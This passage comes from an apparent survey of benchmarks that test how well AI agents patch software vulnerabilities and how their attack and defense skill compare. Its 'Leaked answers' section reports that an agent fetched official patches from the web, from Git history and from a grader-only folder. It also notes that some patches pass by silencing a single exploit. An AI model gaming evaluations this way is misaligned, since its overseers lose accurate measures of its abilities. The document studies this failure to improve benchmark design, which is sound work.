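Multiplying the two results sets a demanding standard. *PatchBench* uses a similar rule and also reports the two results separately. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed the security checks on 81.7% of tasks and the checks of normal behavior on 70.9%, but passed both on only 59.2%. That is close to the rate expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, which is about 58% (0.817 × 0.709).

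### Results on CWE-bench

The researchers tested eleven agents and gave each four attempts at every task. The table shows the four top scorers, the cheapest agent and the one with the lowest score. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that passed.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt | Cost per passing attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
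| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 | $5.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $1.38 |

The four leaders are within three points of each other on single attempts, too close to rank with confidence using the researchers' statistical model. The agents differ much more clearly in cost. Four attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about 16 cents and include a passing patch for 73.6% of tasks, more than Claude Opus 5.5 achieves with one attempt at $1.85. DeepSeek is the better buy if good exploits and tests are already available to pick out a sound patch. If nobody will check the patch, Opus's 9.5-point lead on a single attempt may be worth paying for.

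The leading agents also solved somewhat different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each passed between 193 and 198 tasks at least once, and together they passed 226. Only 20 of the 250 tasks were solved by none of the eleven agents, and the reference patches show that those 20 can be solved.

Scores vary with the programming language and the type of weakness. The best result for C and C++ programs was 75.0%, compared with 58.6% for Python. Across ten categories of weakness, the leading agent scored 79.5% on cryptography and secrets but only 58.3% on trust boundaries and request handling, which concern how far a program trusts what other systems send it. A benchmark containing only memory errors in C could therefore overstate how well AI repairs vulnerabilities in general.

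Agents scored similarly on the public and private tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the 100 public tasks and 67.0% on the 150 private ones. Other agents had larger gaps, up to about eight points, with some scoring higher on the public tasks and others on the private ones, although none of them could have seen either set in training. Evaluators will need to allow for gaps of that size before treating a higher public score as a sign of memorization.

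If a model's provider declines a request, for example because a safety filter blocks it, the attempt counts as a failure. This makes sense for someone choosing a tool, since a refused request leaves the flaw in place. But the resulting success rate understates the skill of any model with a strict filter. If a filter had blocked 4.5% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, its success rate on the rest would have been about 67%, level with the leader's. A ranking this close could reflect the companies' policies on security work as much as their models' ability to do it.

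### How the designs differ

Most other repair benchmarks give the agent more help, cover fewer weaknesses, or both. Two started from public CVE records. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on repairing known flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go programs. *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduced LiveCVEBench, which has fewer tasks but more languages. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software. The table also includes two smaller benchmarks, ZeroDayBench and Vul4Py, as described by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

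| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets besides the code | Source of the flaws | Weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | 230 | Description of the flaw, and in one version its location | Public CVEs | 39 types, 3 languages |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | Bug report | Public CVEs | 74 types, 14 languages |
| Vul4Py | 100 | CVE record, with hints about file and line | Public CVEs | 60 types, Python only |
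| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Either nothing, or a crashing input and its log | Public OSS-Fuzz bugs | Memory errors in C and C++ |
| PatchBench | 213 | Crashing input and error report | Old flaws moved into newer, altered code | 16 types, C and C++ |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | Five levels of information | Injected into real programs | 15 types, 6 languages |
| CWE-bench | 250 | Description of the system and its threats | Newly injected into real programs | 185 types, 8 languages |

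*PatchEval* shows how recent good repair scores are. When it appeared in November 2025, the best of the models and agents that Wei and colleagues tried repaired 53 of the 230 flaws, or 23.0%. Together they repaired 98, but only five flaws were repaired by every one. Most of the successful repairs were simple patches. A year later, the leaders on *CWE-bench* repaired about two thirds of its flaws, though they were given less information than in *PatchEval*. AI repair has probably improved a good deal, but the gap between 23% and 67% doesn't measure by how much, because the tasks differ.

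Models can also learn this work from practice. *CVE-Factory* is mainly a method for turning CVE records into working exercises. Training the open model Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at such exercises raised its score on LiveCVEBench from 5.29% to 35.79%. The model improved even in PHP and C, although the exercises used only Python, JavaScript and Go. The researchers tested the trained model on two repair benchmarks and one benchmark of general command-line work, none of which measures whether it also became better at attack.

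### What happens when the agent has to find the flaw

Shi and colleagues tested the same agents on the same flaws with and without help, which makes *CyberGym-E2E* the best evidence on how much the help matters. With help, the agent receives a crash log and the input that caused the crash, and has to write a patch. Without help, it receives only the program, and has to submit an input that causes a crash, then a patch that stops this crash and leaves the program's tests passing. Agents had 90 minutes per task and, except where noted in the table, $10.

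| Agent | Repairs the flaw when given the crash | Produces its own crash | Also repairs it | Also closes the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The three models score within about four points of each other when they are given the crash, and up to 28 points apart when they are not. In the second case, nearly all the failures occur before the repair. GPT-5.4 produced a passing patch in 97% of the tasks in which it produced a crash (65.9 divided by 67.9), and the rates for the other rows are between 92% and 95%. These rates are higher than those in the first column, probably because the flaws that an agent can trigger are among the easier ones.

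Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery, not repair, is the bottleneck. But their test doesn't measure discovery alone. An agent that notices a missing length check and adds it, but can't construct a file that triggers the crash, scores zero, even though it would have succeeded as a defender. The drop from 87% to 66% therefore reflects the difficulty of both noticing a flaw and proving it, and proving it is closer to an attacker's work.

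The last column shows another limit. An agent passes if it triggers and repairs any flaw in the program, since real programs often contain several. In about two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes, the input recorded for the original flaw still crashed the patched program. These repairs were useful, but an attacker who knew of the recorded flaw could still have exploited it. *CWE-bench* instead requires the agent to close the particular flaws that the researchers inserted. This better indicates whether a defender could rely on the result, though an agent that repaired some other real flaw would get no credit.

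In these experiments, extra spending improved discovery, a skill attackers also use, far more than repair. Removing the $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6% when it had to find the flaw, but only from 84.1% to 85.8% when it received the crash. *PatchBench* reports a similarly small gain for repair. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 a task took Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the 213 tasks were solved by none of the agents tested.

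Grading also helps explain the difference between 87% on one benchmark and 59% on the other. The leading agents on *PatchBench* stopped over 97% of the original crashes, but *PatchBench* applied stricter checks and used flaws whose causes lie away from where the program crashes.

Researchers disagree about how much memorization inflates scores on old flaws. Shi and colleagues compared flaws made public before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% and 13.0%, a difference that chance could explain. *PatchBench* compared the agents' patches with the developers' own. On SEC-bench, an older set of public flaws, about 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers'. Some resemblance is natural, since there are few ways to write a fix such as a length check, but the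 share fell to almost zero on *PatchBench*'s own tasks, where the code had been moved and altered.

The two findings may be compatible. Shi and colleagues made the comparison in the version where the agent must first cause a crash, and remembering a patch provides limited help with that. Memory is more likely to matter when the agent already has the crash and only has to write the fix.

### Repair tests and the need for exploits

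Agents on *CWE-bench* submit only a patch, so the benchmark tests defense without requiring an exploit. The AI Cyber Challenge provides some evidence that systems can also patch real software without an exploit. Three of the seven systems sometimes wrote patches for flaws they had not triggered, and Carney reports that three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without an input that triggered the flaw.

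The network tool shadowsocks, one of the contest programs, shows how this can happen. The organizers planted the same memory error at five places in one large function. Three systems patched some of these places without an input that triggered the error there, even though two of them normally needed such an input to start a patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, some systems recognized the repeated pattern and repaired every instance.

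But *CWE-bench* also requires agents to find the flaw, a skill attackers need too, so it can't measure how well a model that is bad at finding flaws would defend.

The graders still need exploits or crashing inputs, which came from different sources. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to write exploits for all 250 tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* and *PatchBench* used fuzzers, which take little attack skill from a person or a model. In *PatchBench*, one round of ten-minute fuzzing typically produced 33 further crashing inputs per flaw. But these fuzzers find only flaws that make a program visibly misbehave. For a missing permission check, somebody has to work out what an intruder would do and write the exploit, so the benchmark with the widest coverage also needed the most handwritten exploits.

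The need for an exploit also limits what such tests can cover. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues exclude 115 catalogue entries on code quality, such as needless complexity, from their format because no attack can distinguish the bad version from the repaired one. Cleaning up such code may prevent future vulnerabilities, but it would receive no credit in these tests.

Evaluators can measure repair with as little discovery as possible by telling the agent where the flaw is. *PatchBench* and the easier version of *CyberGym-E2E* do this by providing a crashing input, which isolates repair because the agent doesn't have to do the attacker's work of producing one. One version of *PatchEval*, by Wei and colleagues, instead provides the vulnerable function, so the agent needs neither to find the flaw nor to trigger it, although the grader still runs an exploit against the patch.

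## Studies of whether graded fixes are real fixes

Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch has to hold against every input an attacker might send, and a grader can try only some of them. Repair scores such as the 67% on *CWE-bench* therefore depend on how well the grader catches patches that break the feature or leave another way to exploit the flaw.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They collected 112 past bugs (62 in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++) from 84 open-source projects, and put each AI-written patch through four checks:

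1. The program still compiles.
2. The PoC no longer causes the crash in any of ten runs. (Some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally.)
3. The project's existing tests still pass.
4. The tests that the project's maintainers added when they fixed the same bug also pass.

Most security benchmarks stop at the second or third check.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

An example from PHP, a programming language for websites, shows what the fourth check adds. PHP's range() function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or strings. PHP gives each type of value an internal number, and the old code checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding their type numbers and comparing the total with twice the number for a string. But a decimal number and an array can add up to the same total. The call range(9.9, []), whose second endpoint is an empty array,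 therefore made PHP read text that wasn't there and crash.

PHP's maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which keeps the addition but raises an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

But PHP is supposed to accept range(9.9, '0') by converting the string '0' to a number and counting down from 9.9. The defensive patch rejects this call, so a website that relied on it would stop working. Of the four checks, the defensive patch fails only the maintainers' new test, which checks the exact output of this call.

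### Results for three Claude models

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on all 112 bugs, using the same harness each time.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Crash stopped, but new tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 patches |
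| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 patches |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests caught few of these patches, presumably because the tests predate the discovery of the bugs.

The researchers conclude that models have improved much faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying maintainers. Their data support this only if improvement is measured by the proportional drop in failures. The failure rate for stopping crashes fell by more than half, from 22.3% to 9.8%, while the failure rate on the maintainers' tests fell by less than a third, from 56.2% to 39.3%. In percentage points, the score on the maintainers' tests rose more (16.9 points against 12.5), and most of that gain came with Opus 4.7. A benchmark that checks only for the crash would make the problem look nearly solved. Opus 4.7 is older than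 Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer on *CWE-bench*, so the gap between the two scores may have narrowed since.

### Scores that rise faster than the patches improve

Small changes in what the agent knows can change the crash score substantially. On the C and C++ bugs, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 72% of crashes when it had to work out how to build and test each program, and 92% when the prompt included the build and test scripts. Each C or C++ project has its own build procedure, and an agent that can't build the program can't test its patch. The scripts made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects use the same few commands.

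The 20-point jump is five bugs out of 25, with one run per condition, so its exact size is uncertain. On the maintainers' tests, the same scripts added only two successful fixes. Two benchmarks could therefore report quite different crash scores for the same model if only one included a page of instructions.

Giving the agent the PoC affected the two scores even more unevenly in Go, where a PoC is a short program that shows which function fails and how. With the PoC in the prompt, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 59 of the 62 bugs, compared with 43 without it, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. In C and C++, where the PoC is usually an unreadable data file and the agent already had a crash report, the PoC made no difference to either score.

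The Go result bears on whether defense can be measured separately from attack. An agent that has an exploit, or can write one, can keep changing the code until the exploit fails. If the grader then replays the same exploit, the agent's score rises by much more than the quality of its patches. A model that is good at writing exploits could therefore score higher than other models on such a benchmark without understanding the underlying flaws any better.

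### Leaked answers

An agent can also pass by finding the official fix. Le and colleagues documented three ways this happened, all with Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code.

On a bug in a Go compression package, the agent could search the web, which Claude Code allows by default. Its first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official patch. On a bug in a filter for web pages, the agent had the project's full Git history, the record of every past change. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related problem, so the agent found the developers' fix for that problem and copied it almost line for line. A human developer might well have done the same. On a PHP bug, the agent could open a folder intended for the grader, where a settings file gave the location of the official patch. The agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

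Stricter tests don't catch copying, because a copy of the official patch will pass the tests that the maintainers wrote to go with it. Benchmark designers have to keep agents from accessing the official patch. Switching off web search is not enough, because an agent with a command line can still download the project's history. In their main experiments, Le and colleagues deleted the history, hid the grader's files and blocked the public internet.

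They also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to test AI patching. Six supply the full project history, including later fixes. None blocks internet access at the network level. Three (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) judge a patch only by whether one known input still triggers an error. The survey does not include CWE-bench, which blocks internet access.

### Correct fixes scored as failures

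Graders also sometimes reject correct fixes. Claude Code's patch for a flaw in Fiber, a Go toolkit for building websites, was equivalent to the official one. As instructed, Claude Code then added a test of its own, in the same file where the maintainers had put their new test. This changed the surrounding lines, so the grader could not insert the maintainers' test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore the test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' tests.

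A second fault was harder to spot. Before running each command, Claude Code used a smaller model to check whether the command was safe. The researchers' setup had no connection to that model, so each check took about 120 seconds to time out. Fifteen commands would use up the half hour that agents normally had for a task. The delay did the most harm on large projects, where an agent needs many commands, and nothing in the agent's record explained it. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that the model was bad at large projects.

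Problems of this kind each affected between about 5% and 32% of the bugs in a complete run. Even a problem affecting about 5% of bugs could change the order of the leaders on *CWE-bench*. Developers also train new models on attempts that passed a grader, so a wrongly accepted patch teaches the model to hide symptoms or copy answers, and a wrongly rejected one discourages good fixes.

### Six complicated vulnerabilities

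In August 2026 a new research lab at 1Password, the password manager company, published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), which tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on harder repairs. The test used six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. All six became public between March and May 2026, probably too late to be in the models' training data.

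The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of three working conditions and nine prompts. In one condition the model had a single try, in another it could use a checking script and try again, and in the third it could explore freely. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the right kind of fix. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

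According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches succeeded. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but broke something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, created a new one, or both. A grader that checked only security would have passed 46.1% of the patches.

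More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user text could reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often neutralized particular characters in the text, which stopped the known malicious input but might not stop a different one. A sound patch would replace the component with a restricted version that can't run dangerous expressions. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet gave a figure of about 17% when fragile patches are excluded.

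### How far to trust the 26%

The success rate can't be generalized to other vulnerabilities. Six is a small sample, however many patches the models write for each, and the researchers picked these six because they were hard. The average also depends on how many prompts were misleading. 1Password reports success rates of 31% with accurate guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, but a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes 65.0% from the same paper for accurate guidance. The benefit of accurate guidance is therefore unclear, although both accounts agree that wrong guidance lowers the rate to about 15%.

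The grading is a more serious problem. ChatGPT and Claude graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin, which cites the paper's later pages, these automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

The answer key was also wrong for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail. The graders treated the kernel maintainers' first patch as correct, but it contained an error that the maintainers fixed in their next change. Of the 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the paper's overall rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%. In the Chrome case, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design had only moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of these.

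The errors that flyingpenguin identifies suggest that the models' patches are worse than the published figures indicate. Its objection that there is no human baseline is a better defense of the models, because nobody can tell whether 26% is poor without seeing how human programmers do on the same six flaws. Human maintainers also got fixes wrong. The kernel maintainers' first fix was defective, and the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced an AI-assisted patch with one that let any visitor crash the program.

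Several of the people arguing about the study have something at stake. 1Password used the study to introduce its new lab. Trail of Bits, which published a critique, was OpenAI's partner in a patching program that the study criticizes. Hussain (2026), who once worked at Trail of Bits, complains in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the study ignores earlier research and presents comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. 1Password has since conceded that its limits on tools and costs may have held the models back.

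### Sound patches that fail the tests

The results of Le and colleagues are open to a different objection, which is that maintainers' tests may reject good patches. Most bugs can be fixed in more than one way, and a test might, for example, call a function that exists only in the official patch. Gatti (2026) found a similar problem in a benchmark of 20 CVEs, where five security tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points and did not change the ranking.

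If the maintainers' tests were too strict by the same amount, Opus 4.7's score would rise from 60.7% to at most about 68%, still more than 20 points below its crash score. The real error could be larger, because maintainers write tests for their own project, not to judge other people's patches. Le and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on patch quality. They used only bugs whose official fix came with new or substantially revised tests. This meant they didn't have to write their own tests, but it probably favored well-run projects.

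A patch can also fail a test either because it leaves the flaw in place or because it closes the flaw but breaks something legitimate. The defensive PHP patch stops the unsafe read and fails only because it disables a legitimate call. Le and colleagues call a patch that silences the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That is true if the flaw remains, but too harsh if the patch closes it. The operator of a website under attack might accept the PHP patch for a week. 1Password's categories separate the two kinds of failure, and other benchmarks would be more useful to defenders if they did the same.

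Expert reviewers can accept an unexpected but sound patch. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, reviewed patches for the contest's 63 planted flaws by hand in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team labeled patches "semantically incorrect" if they passed every automatic check but didn't correctly fix the flaw. The paper reports that an early Claude Code agent correctly repaired 33 of the flaws and had a semantic correctness rate of about 62%. If that rate is a share of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20 more passed but were wrong. Manual review took so much work that the team ran each agent only once.

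### How much attack skill each check needs

Evaluators who want to measure defense without building up a stock of attacks can choose among several kinds of check.

| Check | What somebody has to supply | Attack skill needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the PoC | One input that triggers the flaw | Some, unless the bug report includes a PoC | Other routes to the flaw, broken features |
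| Search for variants | Further attacks on the patched program | Little for crashes, a lot for flaws such as missing permission checks | Routes that nobody tries, broken features |
| Maintainers' tests | Tests that came with an accepted fix | Usually little | Anything the maintainers overlooked |
| Machine-checked proof | An exact statement of what the program must or must not do | None to check the proof | Anything outside the statement or its assumptions |

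Replaying a PoC may require writing one first. Le and colleagues found no PoC in the public reports for 37 of their 62 Go bugs, so they wrote their own. Writing a PoC still takes less skill than a full attack.

Searching for variants addresses the most common weakness of AI patches in the 1Password study, where models often fixed the path shown in the PoC but missed a parallel path to the same bug. Unless a fuzzer can do the search, the defensive score then depends on the skill of whoever attacks the patched program. Every patch looks sound if the attacker is weak, and a patch that passes this year may fail against next year's models. Two defensive scores are therefore comparable only if the patches faced equally good attacks.

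Maintainers' tests avoid this dependence because they check what the program should do, but they exist only after somebody has fixed the bug. Researchers can therefore use them to measure repair only on old flaws, where the answers may have leaked or been memorized. A company with a newly discovered flaw has no such test for its patch.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input. In formal verification, somebody states exactly what a program must or must not do and proves that it complies. This used to take years of expert work, so few developers of ordinary software attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

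The project began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds altered inputs into one entry point of a library. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude had to prove that the code would not fail on any permitted input, including those no fuzzer had tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program exits normally at each of the 239 entry points, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to compiled code in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

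Nobody has to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because a proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid reasoning, checks them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The AI graders in the 1Password study, which disagreed with human reviewers about a third of the time, offered no such protection.

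Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When Claude repairs a bug and completes the proof, this shows that no permitted input can cause a crash through that entry point. Replaying a PoC or searching for variants cannot show this, because there are too many inputs to try.

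### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it is secure. The file server returns /etc/passwd without crashing, so the statement Claude proved for the 123 libraries could also be true of it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of flaw a logic bug, meaning one that breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave.

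To prove that a server has no path traversal flaw, someone would have to state the rule that it sends only files from the shared folder, and define precisely which files those are. If the definition overlooks a shortcut that leads out of the folder, the proof will be valid but the server will still be vulnerable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a verification company, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

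Proofs also rest on assumptions about the software and hardware underneath. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the proof is written in. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is supporting code that the program needs to run.

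Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are about the compiled program itself, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they apply only to the RISC-V version, and far more computers use x86 processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering the whole run of a common type of x86 Linux program. AI models and human experts produced the proof together.

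Grading patches by proof has a further problem. An agent that only had to prove the absence of crashes could pass by deleting the feature, since code that does nothing never crashes. In the *CWE-bench* formula R = S × F, such a proof could replace the exploits used to measure S for the kinds of flaw it covers, but F would still need ordinary tests or a second proof. Claude did prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. That proof covers function as well as safety, but most programs have no standard that precise.

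A proof-based grader would not need exploits, but the ability it measures could still help an attacker. A proof can fail because the program has a bug. A defender who finds a bug this way repairs it and tries the proof again, but an attacker could start writing an exploit instead.

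## Experiments in which AI both attacks and defends

To compare how well an AI attacks and defends, researchers have to give it both jobs on the same software, because even perfect grading of its patches wouldn't measure how well it attacks. Some researchers set the jobs as separate tasks and compare the success rates. Others have attacking and defending agents work against each other, so a patch helps only if it is applied in time and doesn't break anything.

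### Forty bug bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. The vulnerabilities all came from bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws, with awards from $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, the agent must find a flaw without any description of it. In Exploit, it receives the full bug report and must attack the flaw. In Patch, it must repair a given flaw.

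Zhang, Ji and colleagues illustrate the tasks with Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code didn't check whether a user had the right to delete a project, so one user could delete another's work. To pass Exploit, the agent logs in as one user and deletes the other's project. The grader runs the attack on the flawed program, where it must succeed, and on a repaired copy, where it must fail. One successful patch added a condition to the database command so that it deleted only projects belonging to the right organization. For a patch, the grader checks that the stored exploit fails and that logins, registration and ordinary project work still function.

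The announcement in May 2025 covered five agents, and a later version of the paper added more. Some are commercial coding agents: Claude Code and OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI. The others are models running in a simpler harness that the researchers wrote. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Exploit | Patch | Patch minus Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% | +57.5 |
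| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90.0% | +42.5 |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | +30.0 |
| Custom harness with DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% | +12.5 |
| Custom harness with Gemini 2.5 | 40.0% | 45.0% | +5.0 |
| Custom harness with o3-high | 37.5% | 35.0% | −2.5 |
| Custom harness with GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% | −5.0 |
| Custom harness with Claude 3.7 | 67.5% | 60.0% | −7.5 |

The coding agents appear better at defense than at attack, while the custom agents appear roughly balanced. OpenAI's o3-high, which was tested in both groups, repaired 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% when run in the custom harness, while its attack score differed by only ten points. Most of this model's apparent leaning toward defense therefore came from the software around it.

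The researchers attribute much of the gap to how the agents edit files. Codex CLI has a tool for changing code that checks whether an edit is valid before applying it and reports any errors. The custom agents had no such tool. On one flaw in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning work, GPT-4.1 repeatedly failed to apply its own patch. Difficulty applying patches makes an agent a worse defender, but it has little to do with how well the agent understands security.

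The results also depend on whether the grader checks that a patched program still works. With Claude 3.7, the custom agent stopped the exploit on 34 of the 40 flaws, but only 24 of those patches kept the program working. If the grader had ignored broken features, the agent's repair score would have been 85% instead of 60%, and the agent would have appeared 17.5 points better at defense than at attack, instead of 7.5 points worse.

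Refusals may explain part of the coding agents' lower attack scores. Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, while the other agents rarely or never refused. The differences in attack scores are also uncertain because there were only 40 flaws. The researchers' statistical analysis found that the coding agents were clearly better than most of the custom agents at repair, but that no agent was clearly best at attack.

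*BountyBench* also adds up the bounties across the eight agents in the table, valuing successful patches at $69,508 and successful detections at $9,700. Comparing these sums with the attack results would not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because the sums leave out the harm that the exploits could do, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Fifteen-minute matches

In *BountyBench*, the defender never faces an active opponent. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested defenders against active attackers by entering AI agents in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security contests. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team ran one agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

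Two teams in 23 matches make 46 attempts at each job. The table gives the results under easier and harder definitions of success.

| Result | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captures a user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker captures the administrator's flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
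| Defender also suffers no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers got in. According to the researchers' test, chance would produce such a difference about 2% of the time. The lead disappears when defenders also have to keep their services running, because many of them broke something. Some agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. A captured flag decided only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner.

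The data are too limited to show near-parity between attack and defense, which is how Balassone and colleagues read the stricter results. When defenders have to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the 95% interval for the attackers' lead runs from −3.6 to +29.7 points, which includes both a small lead for defense and a very large one for attack. The statistical test also treats all 46 results as independent, although the two teams in a match have the same type of machine and one team's patch can block the other's attack.

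The comparison also becomes stricter only for the defender, who has to prevent every intrusion, while the attacker still succeeds just by getting into the system. If the attacker had to take full control, defenders would be ahead again, with seven successful defenses to one successful attack.

In the match records, a patch was no sign that a machine was safe. Intruders got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defender had not (24%). The numbers are small, and patching surely didn't cause the break-ins. Some intruders may have got in before the patch. Machines with obvious flaws may also have had more patches and more break-ins, because both sides could find those flaws easily.

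In a match on a machine called Opera, both teams patched flaws and kept all their services running, but one team still broke into the other's machine. Its attacker got in through a web page that treated a visitor's text as code. The same team's defender found a service that ran a program in debugging mode, which would have let an outsider run commands, and switched that mode off without stopping the service. Hack The Box does not publish a list of the flaws on its machines, so nobody could count how many the defenders had missed.

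The defending agent also started with the administrator's password to its own machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address. This difference is realistic, but it means that the 54% and the 28% reflect the starting positions as well as the model's skill. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, since they had to complete several steps in order. People also sometimes redirected agents that were stuck. Alias Robotics, the company that makes the harness, co-wrote the study, which ends with a call for defenders to adopt the harness.

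### The attack-repair difference

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison so far. The team includes Christoph Landolt, who led the work on head starts for defenders in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In one part of the study, three AI systems each had to attack and repair the same 209 publicly known memory errors from 46 open-source projects.

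The researchers summarize each system by its attack-repair difference:

Δ = (D − A) / n

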